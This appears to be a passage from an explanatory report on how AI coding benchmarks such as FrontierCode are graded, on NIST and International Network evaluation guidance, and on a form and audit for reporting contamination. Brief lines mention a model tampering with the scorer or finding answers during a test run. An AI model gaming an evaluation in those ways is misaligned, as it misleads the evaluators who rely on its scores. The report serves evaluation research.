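Running the code checks first also saves money, because judges don't have to read solutions that fail. If 40 of 100 solutions pass the tests, the evaluator pays for 40 reviews instead of 100. The tests must be fair, though, because a judge never sees a good solution that an over-specific test has rejected.

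### How FrontierCode combines the timings

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, uses all three timings. Maintainers write the tests and rubric in advance, code runs the tests during the evaluation, and a language model reviews the finished work. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe several kinds of check:

- Tests added after the agent finishes confirm that the change works, and commands check that the project still builds and follows its style rules.
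- Any tests that the agent wrote must fail on the original code, to show that they detect the problem.
- On tasks with many valid solutions, a language model adapts the reference tests to details of the agent's solution, such as its function names.
- Scope checks limit which files the agent may change and by how much.
- A language model reviews qualities such as readability and good design.

The tests are adapted to avoid a problem in SWE-bench, where over-specific tests rejected valid solutions. But a model that rewrites a test could also remove a requirement that the solution failed to meet. To check for both errors, each task's author tries to pass with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference to make sure it isn't rejected.

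Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would not accept a change that fails them. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

In one task, the agent has to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The program printed the correct text, so a test of its behaviour would pass. The solution still failed a blocker, because a later change to the function would affect only the first line of that warning.

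This kind of grading takes a lot of work to prepare. The maintainers spent over 40 hours on each of the original 150 tasks, more than 6,000 hours in total. Lu and colleagues keep the tasks private to avoid contamination, so outsiders can't check most of the rubrics.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) largely keeps this method, but uses larger tasks from more projects and has 43% more blockers. Some of the new criteria cover thoroughness, such as whether the agent fixes a bug everywhere it occurs when the instructions mention only one place. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the one the project's programmers originally accepted, up from 60% in the first version. The solutions differ partly because reviewers found errors in the originals.

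The update made old and new scores hard to compare. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on version 2.0, a fall of 9.1 points. Kimi K3 fell by 26.5 points, from 44.2% to 17.7%, and SWE-2 dropped from third place to sixth among the eight models compared. No single correction can convert old scores into new ones, so comparing a new model with an older one requires running both on the same version. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page lists the two versions separately.

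The extra blockers alone could account for a large drop. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of meeting each blocker, independently of the others. It will meet all of them 60% of the time if there are 10, but only 49% if there are 14. At 90% per blocker, the figures are 35% and 23%, so the weaker model loses a larger share of its score. The published results don't show how much of the drop came from the extra blockers, harder tasks or less familiar material.

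### What does official guidance say?

NIST released a draft guide, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* still describes it as an initial public draft, and the International Network's best-practice document from July also links to the draft. The voluntary guide covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

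NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective, and it expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. In comments on NIST's draft, researchers at Princeton University argued that it should treat reliability as a separate objective because accuracy alone isn't enough. For example, a test that runs each task once can't show whether a model would succeed again.

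The July document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on NIST's draft. It gives advice that bears on several entries in the comparison table:

- Evaluators should decide explicitly whether to automate the grading, instead of assuming that they will.
- They should compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample.
- They should use the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every model, though the prompts may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance.
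- They should choose the number of items and attempts by weighing statistical precision against cost.

The advice to use the same graders conflicts with CoEval's practice of dropping any judge made by the tested model's developer.

Neither document provides a full procedure for choosing when to fix the correct answers. The International Network's guidance is for evaluators who use existing tests and doesn't cover how to build new ones. It also excludes assessments that need specialist expertise and evaluations of agents, where the choice of timing is often hardest.

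### A form for reporting what remains open

Whatever the design, readers need to know which leaks the evaluator has dealt with. Angulo and colleagues propose a form with four fields to accompany each published score:

1. Strata are results for separate groups of items, such as common and rare diseases, with the number of items in each.
2. The elicitation budget describes how hard the evaluator tried to get a good result, including the harness, the number of attempts and how the evaluator chose between them.
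3. Contamination controls give a separate status for each of the five leak types: controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable.
4. Regeneration records whether others can produce new items by the same procedure.

"Unknown" is a valid entry, because an outside evaluator often can't find out what a closed model trained on. The evaluator should also give the reason: nobody outside the developer could know, someone could have checked but didn't, or the information is confidential. For example, an evaluator can read the transcripts of its own test, so "unknown" for whether the model found answers during the run usually means that nobody checked.

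Angulo and colleagues fill in the form for a clinical genomics test. They mark the direct route as controlled because the evaluator has not published the items with their labels. They mark the derivative route as not controlled because the questions come from published case reports. The temporal route is unknown because developers report their own training cutoffs. The distributional route is not controlled because the test is designed to measure the gap between familiar and harder versions.

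The evaluator first marks acquired contamination as controlled because they turned off the network and reviewed the transcripts. But nobody monitored the test environment's boundary from outside, so under the form's rules the entry becomes "unknown". The form's accompanying software flags the original claim.

The form doesn't record whether a model could tamper with the scorer, which Angulo and colleagues say needs a separate record. It also has no field for when the reference answer was fixed. An evaluator could add the dates of the question, answer and verdict, and the judge's model and version.

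### What do evaluation reports disclose now?

To see how much of this information people already publish, Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine 41 documents, including developers' system cards, benchmark papers and third-party reports. The coders looked at the first capability score in each document's main text. None of the 38 documents in the final results addressed all five types of contamination.

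| Information | Reported in full | At least mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Results by stratum | 39% | 58% |
| Elicitation budget | 13% | 92% |
| Direct contamination | 5% | 21% |
| Derivative contamination | 0% | 11% |
| Temporal contamination | 8% | 16% |
| Distributional contamination | 8% | 11% |
| Acquired contamination | 5% | 38% |
| Regeneration | 11% | 50% |

The figures for acquired contamination cover only the 21 documents whose tests gave the model some way to find answers during the run, and only one of those reported its controls in full. This type couldn't apply to the other 17 documents, so "none addressed all five" is too harsh a description of them. The zero for derivative contamination is more informative, because that type can affect any test based on public sources.

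Because the audit looked only at the first score in each document, it may also have missed controls that a long system card described elsewhere for a different test. It therefore measures what accompanies a typical score, rather than the best reporting each document contains. System cards disclosed the least, perhaps because they cover dozens of tests in limited space.

The coders often disagreed. Their chance-corrected agreement on the eight kinds of information ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, where 1 would be perfect. Some of these values are low because almost every document got the same code. For derivative contamination, the coders gave the same code 79% of the time, but their chance-corrected agreement was still 0.00.

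Coders had more serious trouble with acquired contamination, assigning identical codes only 55% of the time. After the researchers clarified the instructions, 18 disagreements remained, ten of them about whether this type of contamination applied to the test at all. A researcher who had coded none of the documents settled the disputed cases. Angulo and colleagues then added the explicit rules for acquired contamination to the form, but have not yet tested whether these rules help evaluators fill it in consistently.
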